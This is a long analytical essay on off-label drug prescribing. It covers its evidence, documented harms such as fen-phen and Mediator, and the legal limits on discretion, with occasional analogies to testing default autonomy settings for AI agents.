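According to Rusz and colleagues, the agency considered whether patients had an alternative, what the evidence showed, how safe the drug was, and how serious and common the disease was. It asked the manufacturer for all its information on the use. The agency could then issue a "temporary recommendation for use", under which doctors prescribed the drug according to a protocol for monitoring the results. In 2021 France replaced these recommendations with a similar "compassionate prescribing framework".

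The health insurance system could also pay for a recommended use even when a more expensive approved alternative existed. In 2015 the agency issued a recommendation for bevacizumab in macular degeneration, for which the approved drugs worked but were much more expensive.

Baclofen, a muscle relaxant, went through the whole process. Olivier Ameisen, a cardiologist, took high doses to treat his own alcohol dependence and published the case in 2005. Many French patients then asked for the drug, and doctors prescribed it off-label. The French medicines agency issued a temporary recommendation for this use in 2014. In 2017 it cut the maximum dose to 80 mg a day, after a study linked high doses to more hospital admissions and deaths. In 2018 it approved baclofen for alcohol dependence with the same maximum, although trials had given mixed results.

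Without the scheme, the agency could have warned doctors about high doses, but it would have had no official protocol to change. The monitoring worked less well. Doctors registered only a minority of their patients, and the study that prompted the lower dose used insurance records rather than the register. A register also has no randomly chosen comparison group, so it is more useful for detecting dangers than for showing that a drug works.

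### Tabarrok's argument against requiring proof of efficacy

American law requires a company to prove that a drug works before selling it for a first use, but lets doctors prescribe it for a second use without such proof. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued since 2000 that if doctors can judge second uses well enough with the help of journals and guidelines, they can judge first uses too. The FDA could then go back to requiring evidence of safety alone, as it did before 1962. Anyone who accepts off-label prescribing but rejects that conclusion has to explain why the first use is different.

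Tabarrok returned to the subject in September 2025 in *AI and the FDA*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He argues that AI could search thousands of approved drugs for new uses, and that off-label prescribing would let patients benefit without waiting for new FDA trials. His main example is dexamethasone. He estimates that a million people would probably have died in the meantime if the drug had needed new trials to satisfy the FDA.

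The estimate is high but not absurd. The Oxford account cites a model in which dexamethasone saved about 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020 (range 240,000 to 1.4 million). The model assumes that the drug works equally well where oxygen is scarce, which RECOVERY didn't test.

The dexamethasone example supports Tabarrok less than it seems to. Doctors adopted the drug within hours, without waiting for the regulator to review the new indication, because a randomised trial of more than 6,000 patients had just shown that it worked. This supports letting doctors act on strong trial results before the label changes. Hydroxychloroquine is a closer example of what happens when doctors act without such results, and it didn't help the hospital patients who took it.

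Doctors also know more about a drug when they prescribe it for a second use, because the trials for its first use have usually shown what doses people tolerate and which side effects are common. If companies no longer had to prove efficacy, they would run fewer and smaller trials, and doctors would know less when they later prescribed the drugs off-label. Some companies would still run trials to persuade doctors and insurers, as Tabarrok could point out, but Parke-Davis persuaded many doctors to prescribe gabapentin for bipolar disorder without a successful trial.

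One rough test of doctors' judgment is the FDA's review, after the 1962 law, of drugs that companies had put on the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them, about 30%, not effective. Some of those may have worked but never been studied well enough to show it. Even so, many ineffective drugs had stayed in use although doctors had been free to judge them for years.

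In his post, Tabarrok also calls randomised trials "in some sense primitive" and compares good medicine to car repair, where a mechanic who understands the fault simply fixes it. He argues that average trial results should matter less as biologists learn more about each patient's disease. That may become true for some diseases, especially cancers with a known genetic cause. But hydroxychloroquine had a plausible mechanism too. In RECOVERY's report on the drug, Horby and colleagues note that stopping the virus in the laboratory took higher concentrations than doctors had measured in the blood of malaria patients.

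During the pandemic, former British prime minister Tony Blair similarly suggested allowing wide use of unproven drugs outside trials. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a report from the Institute of Global Change*, Horby called the idea "well meaning but misguided" and said it would slow progress towards better treatments.

AI makes that objection more important, because it can produce candidates much faster than doctors can. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system proposes 1,000 new uses for old drugs and 50 of them work. If doctors prescribed from the list without trials, 95% of the uses they tried would be worthless. Now suppose a trial detects a use that works 80% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 5% of the time. Testing every use once would favour 40 that work and about 48 that don't, so more than half of the favourable results would be wrong. Testing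 the favoured uses again would leave 32 that work and two or three that don't.

AI-driven repurposing therefore strengthens the case for cheap, fast trials like RECOVERY. Tabarrok is right that the FDA's process can be too slow and that patients die while they wait. The dexamethasone case supports making trials faster and letting doctors act on the results at once.

### What a trial of a wider AI default would involve

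No source describes an equivalent for AI autonomy, so what follows is an inference from the medical case. Deployers who loosen their agents' settings resemble doctors trying a drug for a new use. Their experience can suggest which settings are worth testing, but it can't easily show that a setting is safe, because good results may come from cautious deployers choosing easier tasks or keeping better backups.

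Before making a looser setting the default, as Anthropic did with its coding agent in 2026, a developer could test it on disposable copies of real systems, much as animal tests and small safety trials come before large drug trials. It could then randomly assign similar, consenting users to the old setting or the new one. It would decide in advance what counts as serious harm, including harm to people outside the deployer's company. An independent committee would review the results as they came in and tell the people running the test if the evidence became strong enough to act on, as RECOVERY's committee was meant to do. The developer would publish the results whatever they were.

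Such a trial would need to be large, because serious failures may be rare. If the old setting causes serious harm in one task in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. A drug company would need years to recruit that many patients, but the developer of a popular coding agent might collect that many tasks in days. It would need more tasks if many came from the same users or projects.

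An agent's logs can also record more than a medical chart usually does, including which setting was on and which commands the agent ran, so a developer would have fewer gaps to fill than Jung and colleagues did. But the logs won't show a customer's lost sales or a flaw found six months later, so the trial would have to follow up with the people affected. Some of them may not know that an agent was involved.

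## How off-label use has harmed patients

Few off-label uses go through a trial like RECOVERY, and doctors adopt many of them on little evidence. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the uses of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those uses had little or no scientific support.

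### How common weakly supported use is

The estimate is based on a commercial survey in which 3,500 doctors reported on the patients they saw during two consecutive working days each quarter. The data covered 403,957 consultations, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006). The researchers took the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others chosen at random, and checked each pairing of drug and diagnosis against the label. They then looked up the off-label pairings in DRUGDEX, a drug compendium. They counted a use as supported if DRUGDEX listed at least good evidence for it, from controlled trials or rigorous observation of patients.

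Across the country, that came to about 150 million off-label uses in a year, of which 109 million (73%) had weak support or none. That percentage has a wide margin of error (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%) and depends on the judgement of one compendium's editors. Weak or missing support also doesn't mean that the treatments failed. The two drugs with the highest off-label shares were gabapentin (83%), which its maker had promoted illegally, and amitriptyline (81%), which specialists recommend for nerve pain.

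Newer American figures depend heavily on how researchers count off-label use. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) examined 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 people reported in a national household survey between 2016 and 2021. About 44% of the prescriptions were off-label if the drug had to be approved for the condition the patient was taking it for, but only 25% were if the drug had to be approved for any condition the patient had. The looser test counts a prescription of amitriptyline, which is approved for depression, as on-label when a patient with depression takes it for nerve pain.

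Off-label prescribing is much more common for some groups of patients and some drugs. *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 56% of prescriptions were off-label or unlicensed. In 2019, Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for trazodone, an antidepressant that doctors often give for insomnia and anxiety. At least 85% were off-label, according to *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025).

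These studies measure how often doctors prescribe off-label. To find out whether patients suffer more harm when they do, researchers need records that link each prescription to its purpose and the patient's outcome.

### Adverse events in Quebec

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009 from a network of primary care clinics in Quebec. The study used the clinics' electronic record, which asked doctors for the reason for every new prescription and every decision to stop a drug. Boggs reported for Reuters Health, in *Adverse events more common with off-label drug use*, that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

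The researchers counted an adverse drug event when a doctor stopped a drug because of its side effects. They found 3,484 events and reported their frequency per 10,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking one drug for a month. MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* gives examples, including agitation in patients taking amitriptyline for migraine.

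The third column below converts those rates into events per year among 1,000 patients who each take one drug. For an unsupported off-label use, 1,000 patients × 12 months gives 12,000 person-months, and 12,000 × 21.7 ÷ 10,000 is about 26 events. The hazard ratio compares each rate with the on-label rate after adjusting for differences between the patients and drugs.

| Type of use | Events per 10,000 person-months | Events per 1,000 patients in a year | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
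|---|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 15 | 1 (reference) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 24 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 13.2 | 16 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label, no strong evidence | 21.7 | 26 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |

Before adjustment, unsupported uses had about 11 more events a year per 1,000 patients than on-label uses. Part of that difference has other causes, such as the mix of drugs. Multiplying the 15 on-label events by the adjusted ratio of 1.54 gives about 23, or eight extra events. Even those eight may not all be due to the unsupported use, because nobody assigned patients to it at random.

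Steven Feldman, an American dermatologist, objected to Boggs that patients often receive an off-label drug because approved ones have failed or aren't available, so they may have been more likely to do badly anyway. He added that the risk was low in both groups, and thought the data, if anything, supported leaving doctors alone. His point about earlier failures is fair, but Blankart and Lichtenberg report that sicker patients in the Quebec research were less likely to receive off-label drugs, which would tend to make off-label use look safer than it is.

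The way the study counted events could also explain part of the gap. Patients often put up with a dry mouth or some drowsiness if a drug relieves their pain, and stop taking it if it doesn't. A drug that doesn't work would then produce more recorded events than an effective one with identical side effects. That would still be bad for patients, since they suffered the side effects for nothing, but the problem would not be greater toxicity.

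The study's estimate for the well-supported uses is less certain because they made up only about 3,400 of the prescriptions. The true rate could be somewhat lower than the on-label rate or as much as 38% higher. Several other factors mattered more than label status. Patients taking five to seven drugs had about three times the risk of those taking one or two, and McGill University's *BEWARE* reports a more than fivefold risk for those taking eight or more.

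Some patients will accept a higher risk because they have run out of approved treatments. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed 226 patients who had already tried a median of three treatments. Of these patients, 31.4% had a complete response to the off-label drug and 36.3% had a partial one, while 26.5% had adverse effects and 4.9% had severe ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the patients may have improved without the drug. But after three failed treatments, those figures could make an off-label drug a reasonable choice for a patient even when the evidence is weak.

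Averages like these can hide a few uses that seriously harm patients. The Quebec researchers would have missed any harm that doctors didn't connect with the drug, and the worst cases went on for so long because doctors didn't make that connection.

### Fenfluramine with phentermine

Fenfluramine and phentermine both suppress appetite. The FDA approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for use alone and for a few weeks. In the 1990s American doctors began prescribing them together, often for many months, so both the combination and the duration were off-label. Patients called the combination "fen-phen". Some evidence supported it. In a trial of 121 people that Michael Weintraub and colleagues published in 1992, the combination helped patients lose weight. By 1996, prescriptions for the two drugs exceeded 18 million a year.

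*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) describes how doctors discovered the harm. In May 1996 a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota repaired a leaking heart valve in a 41-year-old woman and saw that it was glistening white. Valves damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug, look like that, but the patient had never taken it. Two months later another doctor learned that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months.

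In January 1997 a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, phoned the clinic to ask whether diet drugs could damage heart valves. Staff who did heart scans in Fargo had noticed 12 patients with odd-looking valves, all of whom had taken fen-phen. By April the doctors had 24 cases, all women, with an average age of 44. Eight had newly discovered high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and five had needed heart surgery.

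None of the doctors who prescribed the diet drugs had evaluated the heart problems. Patients saw one doctor to lose weight and, about a year later, another for shortness of breath. Neither doctor had much reason to connect the drugs to the heart problems until someone compared several patients.

The 24 cases were good evidence that something was wrong, since this kind of valve damage is rare in women of that age. One patient's heart scan had been normal two years before the abnormal one. But as *Valve Disease and Diet Pills* notes, a report like this can't show how often the damage occurs. When the FDA (1997) warned doctors on 8 July, it acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cause and effect.

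The warning brought in much better evidence within weeks. CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) describes five surveys of heart scans from people without obvious heart symptoms who had taken fenfluramine or the closely related dexfenfluramine. Overall, 32.8% had leaking valves that met the FDA's definition, while the FDA would have expected 5% or fewer. The manufacturers withdrew both drugs at the FDA's request on 15 September 1997, 16 months after the first operation but 24 years after the FDA approved fenfluramine.

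Most of the people in those surveys were not randomly chosen, so the figure of about a third may be too high. In *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* (2008), Dahl, Allen and colleagues later reported on 5,743 users scanned at one cardiology clinic. They found valve leaks of at least the same severity in 19.6% of women and 11.8% of men, and the risk rose with length of treatment.

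Weintraub's trial could have detected a problem this common, but the researchers measured weight and did not scan patients' hearts. If roughly 60 people took the drugs and a fifth developed leaks, scans would have found about 12 cases.

The off-label use caused only part of the damage. Of the 113 patients whose cases met the FDA's definition, 16 had taken only dexfenfluramine, which the FDA had approved in 1996 for longer treatment, and none had taken only phentermine. Fenfluramine and its relative dexfenfluramine were dangerous however doctors combined them. But doctors who followed the label would have stopped fenfluramine after a few weeks, so most patients would have taken far less of it.

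### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier made fenfluramine and also sold a related drug, benfluorex, under the name Mediator. From 1976 French doctors could prescribe it, alongside a diet, to patients with high levels of fat in the blood and to overweight patients with diabetes. Many prescribed it just for weight loss. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Mediator largement prescrit comme amaigrissant* reports that an audit of 568 prescriptions from April 1997 in Burgundy found that 35% were off-label. Nearly nine in ten of the off-label prescriptions for women were for weight loss.

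About 80% of people who took benfluorex in 2008 took no other diabetes drug, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator*. This suggests that the off-label share had grown, but it is weaker evidence than the earlier figure because some of these people could have been diabetics who were otherwise treated only by diet.

Government inspectors investigated Mediator (benfluorex) after its withdrawal. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR*, explain that the body turns both benfluorex and fenfluramine into the same active substance, norfenfluramine. At the recommended doses, the two drugs produced about the same amount of it in the blood, so people who took Mediator were in effect taking fenfluramine.

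In 1995, French regulators learned that fenfluramine and similar drugs could cause a rare and deadly form of high blood pressure in the lungs. They restricted "all" appetite suppressants, meaning those authorised as such. Benfluorex was authorised as a treatment for metabolic disorders, so the restrictions did not cover it. That same year, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in preparations they mixed themselves, because it considered the drug an appetite suppressant. The inspectors called this a serious inconsistency and a missed opportunity.

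Benfluorex stayed on sale in France for 12 years after fenfluramine was withdrawn. According to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, it left the Italian and Spanish markets in 2004 and 2005. About 300,000 French patients a year were still taking it when Irène Frachon, a chest physician in Brest, began to suspect that it was damaging hearts.

For *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) reviewed the records of 682 patients treated at their hospital for a leaking mitral valve. They found 27 whose leak had no known cause and matched each with two patients whose leak had a known cause. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient belonged to then asked patients and their doctors which drugs the patients had taken. Of the 27 patients with unexplained leaks, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with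 3 of the 54 others.

In the first group, 19 people had taken the drug and 8 had not, compared with 3 and 51 in the second, so the odds ratio is (19/8) ÷ (3/51), or about 40. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of dexfenfluramine, it was 17, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 83. The study was too small to measure the risk precisely, but even an odds ratio of 3.5 is a large effect. France withdrew the drug in November 2009.

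Two larger studies examined people with diabetes, the group for whom regulators had approved the drug. In one, the risk of hospital admission for valve disease was 3.1 times as high among 43,044 diabetics who took benfluorex as among about a million who didn't. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012) reports the other, a randomised trial sponsored by Servier that compared benfluorex with another diabetes drug, pioglitazone. Among 615 patients who had heart scans before and after treatment, valve leaks appeared or grew worse in 27% of those on benfluorex and 11% of those on pioglitazone. Nearly all the leaks were minor after one year, and none was moderate or severe.

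The trial enrolled its first patients in 2006, about 30 years after benfluorex went on sale. It assigned drugs at random, so it is the best evidence that benfluorex itself caused the leaks. It also shows that keeping to the label would not have protected patients. Off-label prescribing made the harm worse because it exposed many non-diabetic people to the drug, who had less to gain from it.

Researchers still disagree about how many people died. Fournier and Zureik estimated 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths in France. In a *Letter to the Editor* (2012), Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu, who worked for Servier, objected that the estimate relied on a series of assumptions. One was that 43% of the patients admitted died of valve disease, a share taken from North American data. They proposed 26% or 7.7% instead, which would reduce the estimate to about 800 or 240 deaths. The 7.7%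 figure is probably too low because it comes from patients followed for only a few years. In a 2023 news report, ThePrint put the number of deaths at 500 or more.

In December 2023 the Paris appeal court ruled that those responsible for selling Mediator had knowingly hidden that the drug suppressed appetite (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023). It held that Servier should have warned regulators, doctors and patients about the risks to the lungs from 1995 and to heart valves from 1997. The court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to repay about €416 million to health insurers. Servier said it would appeal to France's highest court.

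Going by the court's findings, a doctor could have read Mediator's label carefully without learning that the drug was closely related to one that regulators had removed from sale. The case shows how much a label depends on what the manufacturer discloses, though the inspectors warned against generalising from a single drug, and most manufacturers don't deceive regulators on this scale.

### Antipsychotics for people with dementia

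People with dementia sometimes become severely agitated, aggressive or psychotic. For decades doctors have treated these symptoms with antipsychotics, drugs developed for schizophrenia. In the 1990s doctors turned to newer antipsychotics such as risperidone, which the FDA approved in late 1993 and which seemed to have fewer side effects.

In April 2005 the FDA warned that the newer antipsychotics increased the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. It had pooled 17 placebo-controlled trials, most lasting about ten weeks. In a typical trial, around 4.5% of patients taking the drugs died, compared with 2.6% of those on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 53 patients treated. The agency required a boxed warning and in 2008 extended it to the older antipsychotics, which doctors had been using since the 1950s.

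Case reports would never have revealed this. The deaths were mostly from heart problems and infections such as pneumonia, which kill many frail old people anyway. A doctor who treated 50 patients for ten weeks would have seen about two deaths instead of the expected one, and would have had no reason to blame the drug. Individual trials were also too small, and only the pooled results made the difference clear.

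Antipsychotics have modest benefits for patients with Alzheimer's disease. A 2006 trial randomly assigned 421 outpatients with the disease to one of three antipsychotics or a placebo. Between 26% and 32% of patients improved on the drugs, compared with 21% on placebo. The researchers concluded that side effects offset the advantages for most patients. A doctor may still reasonably prescribe an antipsychotic when a patient is in danger or is endangering others and nothing else has worked.

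The practice continues despite twenty years of warnings. NEJM Clinician reports that 4% of Americans aged 65 and over received an antipsychotic prescription in 2024, up from 2.7% in 2015. Some have schizophrenia or another approved condition, but pharmacies that supply long-term care homes accounted for about a third of the increase, which probably reflects treatment for disturbed behaviour.

In 2023, after trials had shown a modest benefit, the FDA approved one antipsychotic, brexpiprazole, for agitation in Alzheimer's disease, a use that had been off-label. The approval gave doctors better evidence about benefit and dose, but the drug carries the same boxed warning as other antipsychotics about deaths in elderly patients with dementia.

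### Recombinant factor VIIa

Recombinant factor VIIa is a manufactured version of a protein that helps blood clot. The FDA approved it in 1999 for people with haemophilia whose bodies reject the usual clotting treatment. Surgeons and emergency doctors soon tried it on patients without haemophilia who were bleeding heavily, and some early reports were dramatic. If a patient is bleeding to death and the bleeding stops soon after an injection, the doctor will naturally credit the drug.

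Hospital use grew much faster than the evidence. Logan, Yank and Stafford estimated from American hospital records that off-label use rose more than 140-fold between 2000 and 2008. By 2008, 97% of hospital use was off-label, mostly for heart surgery, injuries and bleeding in the brain.

Early results in brain haemorrhage gave doctors reason to hope. In a 2005 trial with 399 patients, the drug limited the growth of the bleed, and fewer treated patients died. A larger trial, published in 2008 with 841 patients, confirmed that the bleeds grew less but found no improvement in survival or disability, so the size of the bleed had been a poor guide to those outcomes.

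The drug could also cause unwanted clots. Levi and colleagues pooled 35 randomised trials in 2010 and found clots in the arteries, which can cause heart attacks and strokes, in 5.5% of people who received factor VIIa and 3.2% of those on placebo. Among people aged 75 or over, the figures were 10.8% and 4.1%. Many of the patients who received the drug in hospitals were older, so they faced a serious risk for a benefit that trials had failed to confirm.

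Patients with haemophilia lack part of the normal clotting process, and the drug works around the missing part. Untreated bleeding can cripple or kill them, so an injection that might be a bad choice for another patient can be well worth the risk for them.

### Why the harm took so long to find

Doctors discovered the fen-phen damage through case reports because it looked unusual and appeared in people who rarely have it. That method depends on someone noticing a pattern, and it doesn't show how often the harm occurs. Rusz and colleagues cite 820 serious adverse events, 130 of them fatal, that were linked to off-label use in a European database between 2001 and 2004. Nobody can tell whether that is high or low without knowing how many patients were treated. Doctors also fail to report many events.

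Studies that compare users with non-users can estimate a rate or a relative risk, and they can cover far more people than a trial. But the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. A modest difference between the patients could explain much of a hazard ratio of 1.54, as in Quebec. Such a difference matters less for an odds ratio of 17, although Frachon's team still had to check that diabetes and obesity weren't responsible.

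Randomised trials deal with that problem, but they find only the harms that researchers look for and that appear before the trial ends. The benfluorex trial found minor heart-valve leaks after a year but couldn't show how many would become serious. The antipsychotic trials had recorded deaths, but nobody could see the excess until the FDA pooled their results.

A long period without reports of harm is weak evidence that a use is safe. Benfluorex had been on sale for more than 20 years when doctors published the first case of valve disease linked to it, in 2003.

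### Judging a use by its evidence

The Quebec study and the four cases suggest that the strength of the evidence for a use predicts harm better than its label status does. Off-label uses with strong evidence had nearly the same rate of adverse events as on-label ones. Benfluorex damaged heart valves in the patients it was approved for, and brexpiprazole kept its warning when the FDA approved it for agitation.

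However, the evidence needs to cover a drug's harms as well as its benefits. Fen-phen did help people lose weight, but doctors lacked evidence about its harms over the length of time their patients were taking it. When that evidence is missing, a limit on the label can protect patients from harms the regulator hasn't fully identified. The FDA, for example, had limited fenfluramine to a few weeks of use without knowing that it damaged heart valves.

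None of these medical sources discusses AI, but by the same reasoning, a system's default setting would be open to revision, and the developer would need evidence to support it. A deployer that extends an agent's autonomy after careful testing may be acting more safely than one that accepts a default nobody has tested for its kind of work.

The evidence would have to match the way the deployer plans to use the agent, and testers would have to look for the harm in question. Testers who count only the programming tasks an agent completes could miss deleted backups or exposed passwords, much as Weintraub's team measured weight and missed any damage to the heart.

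In 1995, French regulators sorted drugs by their authorised purpose, and a drug that acted like fenfluramine escaped restriction because its label described it as something else. Rules that sort AI systems by intended purpose, as the EU's AI Act does, could lead to a similar mistake. Two agents with the same access to a company's servers can do the same damage, whether their makers describe them as coding tools or office assistants.

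Requiring a large trial before every change of setting would be unreasonable. Feldman's point about low absolute risk applies here. If the worst likely outcome is a few minutes of lost work, a deployer can simply try the new setting and watch what happens. Deployers should need more evidence when a failure could do more damage or would be harder to notice. An agent that can alter customer records needs stronger evidence than one that can crash a test server, because a crash is obvious at once, while the person who changed the setting may not notice the altered records for months.

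## Where the law takes discretion away

American doctors can't use every medical product off-label, because Congress or the FDA has limited the uses of a few drugs and devices or set conditions on their sale. Vets have less freedom than doctors when they treat farm animals, and farmers have very little when they spray pesticides. One plausible explanation is that the law allows less discretion the more a use endangers people who didn't choose it. If so, this matters for AI agents, because some can harm only the deployer and others can harm strangers.

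### Growth hormone

Doctors give human growth hormone to children whose bodies make too little of it. Bodybuilders also take it to build muscle, and some clinics sell it as a treatment for ageing. In 1990 Congress made it a crime to supply the hormone for uses like the last two, in the same act that brought anabolic steroids under the drug-abuse laws.

Under the U.S. Code, a person may distribute growth hormone for human use only on a doctor's order, and only to treat a disease or recognised medical condition for which the FDA has authorised it. Anyone who knowingly distributes it for another use faces up to five years in prison, or ten if the offence involves someone under 18. The Drug Enforcement Administration may investigate these offences. A doctor who supplied the hormone for a disease outside the FDA's authorisation could be committing a felony, even with good evidence that it worked.

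In practice, the ban still depends on doctors' judgement. Growth hormone deficiency in adults is an approved use, so a clinic that readily diagnoses the deficiency can sell the hormone to people who mainly want to feel younger. Cronin (2009) found little support in the law for requiring doctors to run tests before making that diagnosis.

It seems more likely that lawmakers passed this law because they doubted that most of the hormone's buyers were patients than because they wanted to prevent harm to third parties. The side effects, such as swelling, joint pain and raised blood sugar, fall on the person who takes the hormone. An athlete's rivals are also harmed, but Congress doesn't usually use the threat of prison to protect people from losing in sport.

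### Thalidomide

The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful skin complication of leprosy, nearly four decades after the drug had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. The agency required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and limited pharmacies to dispensing four weeks' supply at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. Men had to use condoms, because the drug could be present in semen.

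None of these conditions limited which diseases a doctor could treat with thalidomide. In 1999 researchers reported that about a third of 84 patients with advanced multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had responded to the drug. Cancer doctors soon prescribed it widely, although the FDA did not approve it for myeloma until 2006. The greatest risk was to a fetus, which couldn't consent, and the FDA addressed that risk directly while leaving doctors free to find new uses.

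In 2007 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to require programmes of this kind. The manufacturer has to run the programme and faces initial fines of up to $250,000 per violation if it doesn't. If the failure continues after a written notice, the fines can double every 30 days, up to $10 million in one proceeding. The fines give the manufacturer a financial reason to check on the doctors and pharmacies that handle its drug, a reason it doesn't have with amitriptyline.

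### Electric shock devices

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe intellectual and developmental disabilities. Some bang their heads or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain damage or blindness. The Center, alone among American facilities, gives some of these patients an electric shock through the skin when they hurt themselves or attack others, using devices it makes itself.

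In 2020, the FDA first banned the use of the devices to treat self-injury and aggression. It had found risks including burns, panic and post-traumatic stress disorder, and only weak evidence of lasting benefit. It did not ban similar devices for quitting smoking. A smoker can usually control the device, switch it off and tell a doctor if something is wrong, but the Center's patients often can't do any of this.

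The Center sued, and so did parents and guardians who wanted the treatment to continue. The Food and Drug Law Institute's account of the case, *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), notes that the FDA had never before tried to ban a device for one use while allowing others, and that nobody had ever challenged a device ban in court.

In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban by two votes to one. The majority relied on section 396, which protects a practitioner's authority to use any "legally marketed device" for any condition. Because the shock devices were still on the market for smokers, the majority held that doctors could use them for other conditions too. The FDA argued that its power to ban a device completely included the power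 to ban one use. The majority replied that a greater power does not always include a lesser one, and that section 396 barred the FDA from banning a single use. It added that Congress is explicit when it wants to list a product's permitted uses, citing the growth hormone law.

In dissent, Chief Judge Srinivasan asked why Congress would force the FDA to choose between allowing a dangerous use and banning a good one. The FDA already regulates some devices differently according to their use. For example, it treats devices that stimulate the brain through the scalp as riskier when the maker intends them for depression rather than insomnia. The dissent has the better policy argument, whatever section 396 meant at the time.

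In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to ban a device "for one or more intended uses". A device under such a ban no longer counts as legally marketed for those uses. FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* (2022) objected that this would let the agency regulate the practice of medicine. The objection has some merit, since the agency can now forbid a particular treatment while the device stays on sale.

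The FDA has been slow to use its new power. It started again with its *Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024), which would still allow approved research on the devices. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency expected to issue a final rule in May 2026. The month ended without one, according to *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, a STAT article reposted by JBizNews.

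The harm falls on the patient, as it does with amitriptyline, but here a guardian agrees to the treatment on the patient's behalf. The families can fairly answer that guardians make many medical decisions, and that Massachusetts also requires several practitioners to certify the treatment, two kinds of committee to ratify it, and a state court to find it appropriate. Even so, the FDA's distinction between smokers and disabled patients depends largely on who can refuse or stop the shocks.

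### Animals that people eat

Vets depend on off-label drugs even more than doctors do, because few companies seek approval for every species. Until the 1990s the practice was illegal, though the FDA usually tolerated it. The Animal Medicinal Drug Use Clarification Act of 1994 allowed vets to use approved animal and human drugs outside the label, which American rules call "extralabel use". A vet may, for instance, give amitriptyline to an anxious dog, but must have a genuine professional relationship with the owner and the animal.

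The rules are much stricter for animals that people eat or milk. The vet must first consider drugs that the FDA has approved for the purpose in food animals. If none is suitable, the vet may prescribe a drug off-label but must set a longer withdrawal period (the time between the last dose and the sale of meat or milk). The farmer must track which animals received the drug. If illegal residues still reach the food, the off-label use was unlawful.

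The FDA bars extralabel use of some drugs in food animals. It bars chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, because the drug can in rare cases destroy a person's ability to make blood cells, and scientists have not established a safe level in food. It bars fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, because their use in animals can breed resistant bacteria that then infect people. A vet may still use a fluoroquinolone in cattle, but only as its label directs.

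The rule for cephalosporins, which doctors rely on for serious infections, is more precise. Since 2012 the FDA has barred vets from giving most of them to cattle, pigs, chickens or turkeys at an unapproved dose, for an unapproved length of time or by an unapproved route. These are the features of the treatment that most affect resistance. Vets also may not use the drugs to prevent disease. But a vet who keeps to the labelled regimen for that kind of animal may treat a disease that the label doesn't mention.

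### Pesticides

A farmer has far less freedom with a pesticide than a doctor has with a drug. The Environmental Protection Agency approves each product and its label, and federal law forbids using the product in a way inconsistent with that label. A farmer who knowingly breaks the rule can go to jail for up to 30 days, and a commercial sprayer for up to a year. Pesticides drift onto neighbouring land, run into rivers and remain on food, so many of the people at risk have no say in the decision.

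The law does allow some departures from the label. A farmer can generally use less than the labelled dose, and can spray a listed crop against a pest the label doesn't mention, unless the label forbids it. Spraying an unlisted crop or exceeding the labelled dose is illegal. As with cephalosporins, the user has some choice about which pest or disease to target but little about the exposure.

States and the EPA, rather than individual farmers, decide on wider exceptions for unlabelled uses. A state can register an additional use to meet a special local need, and the EPA then has 90 days to object. For a food crop, the EPA must already have set a legal limit for the residue. In an emergency, such as an outbreak of a new pest, a state can ask the EPA for a temporary exemption. If there is no time to wait, the state can authorise the use itself for up to 15 days.

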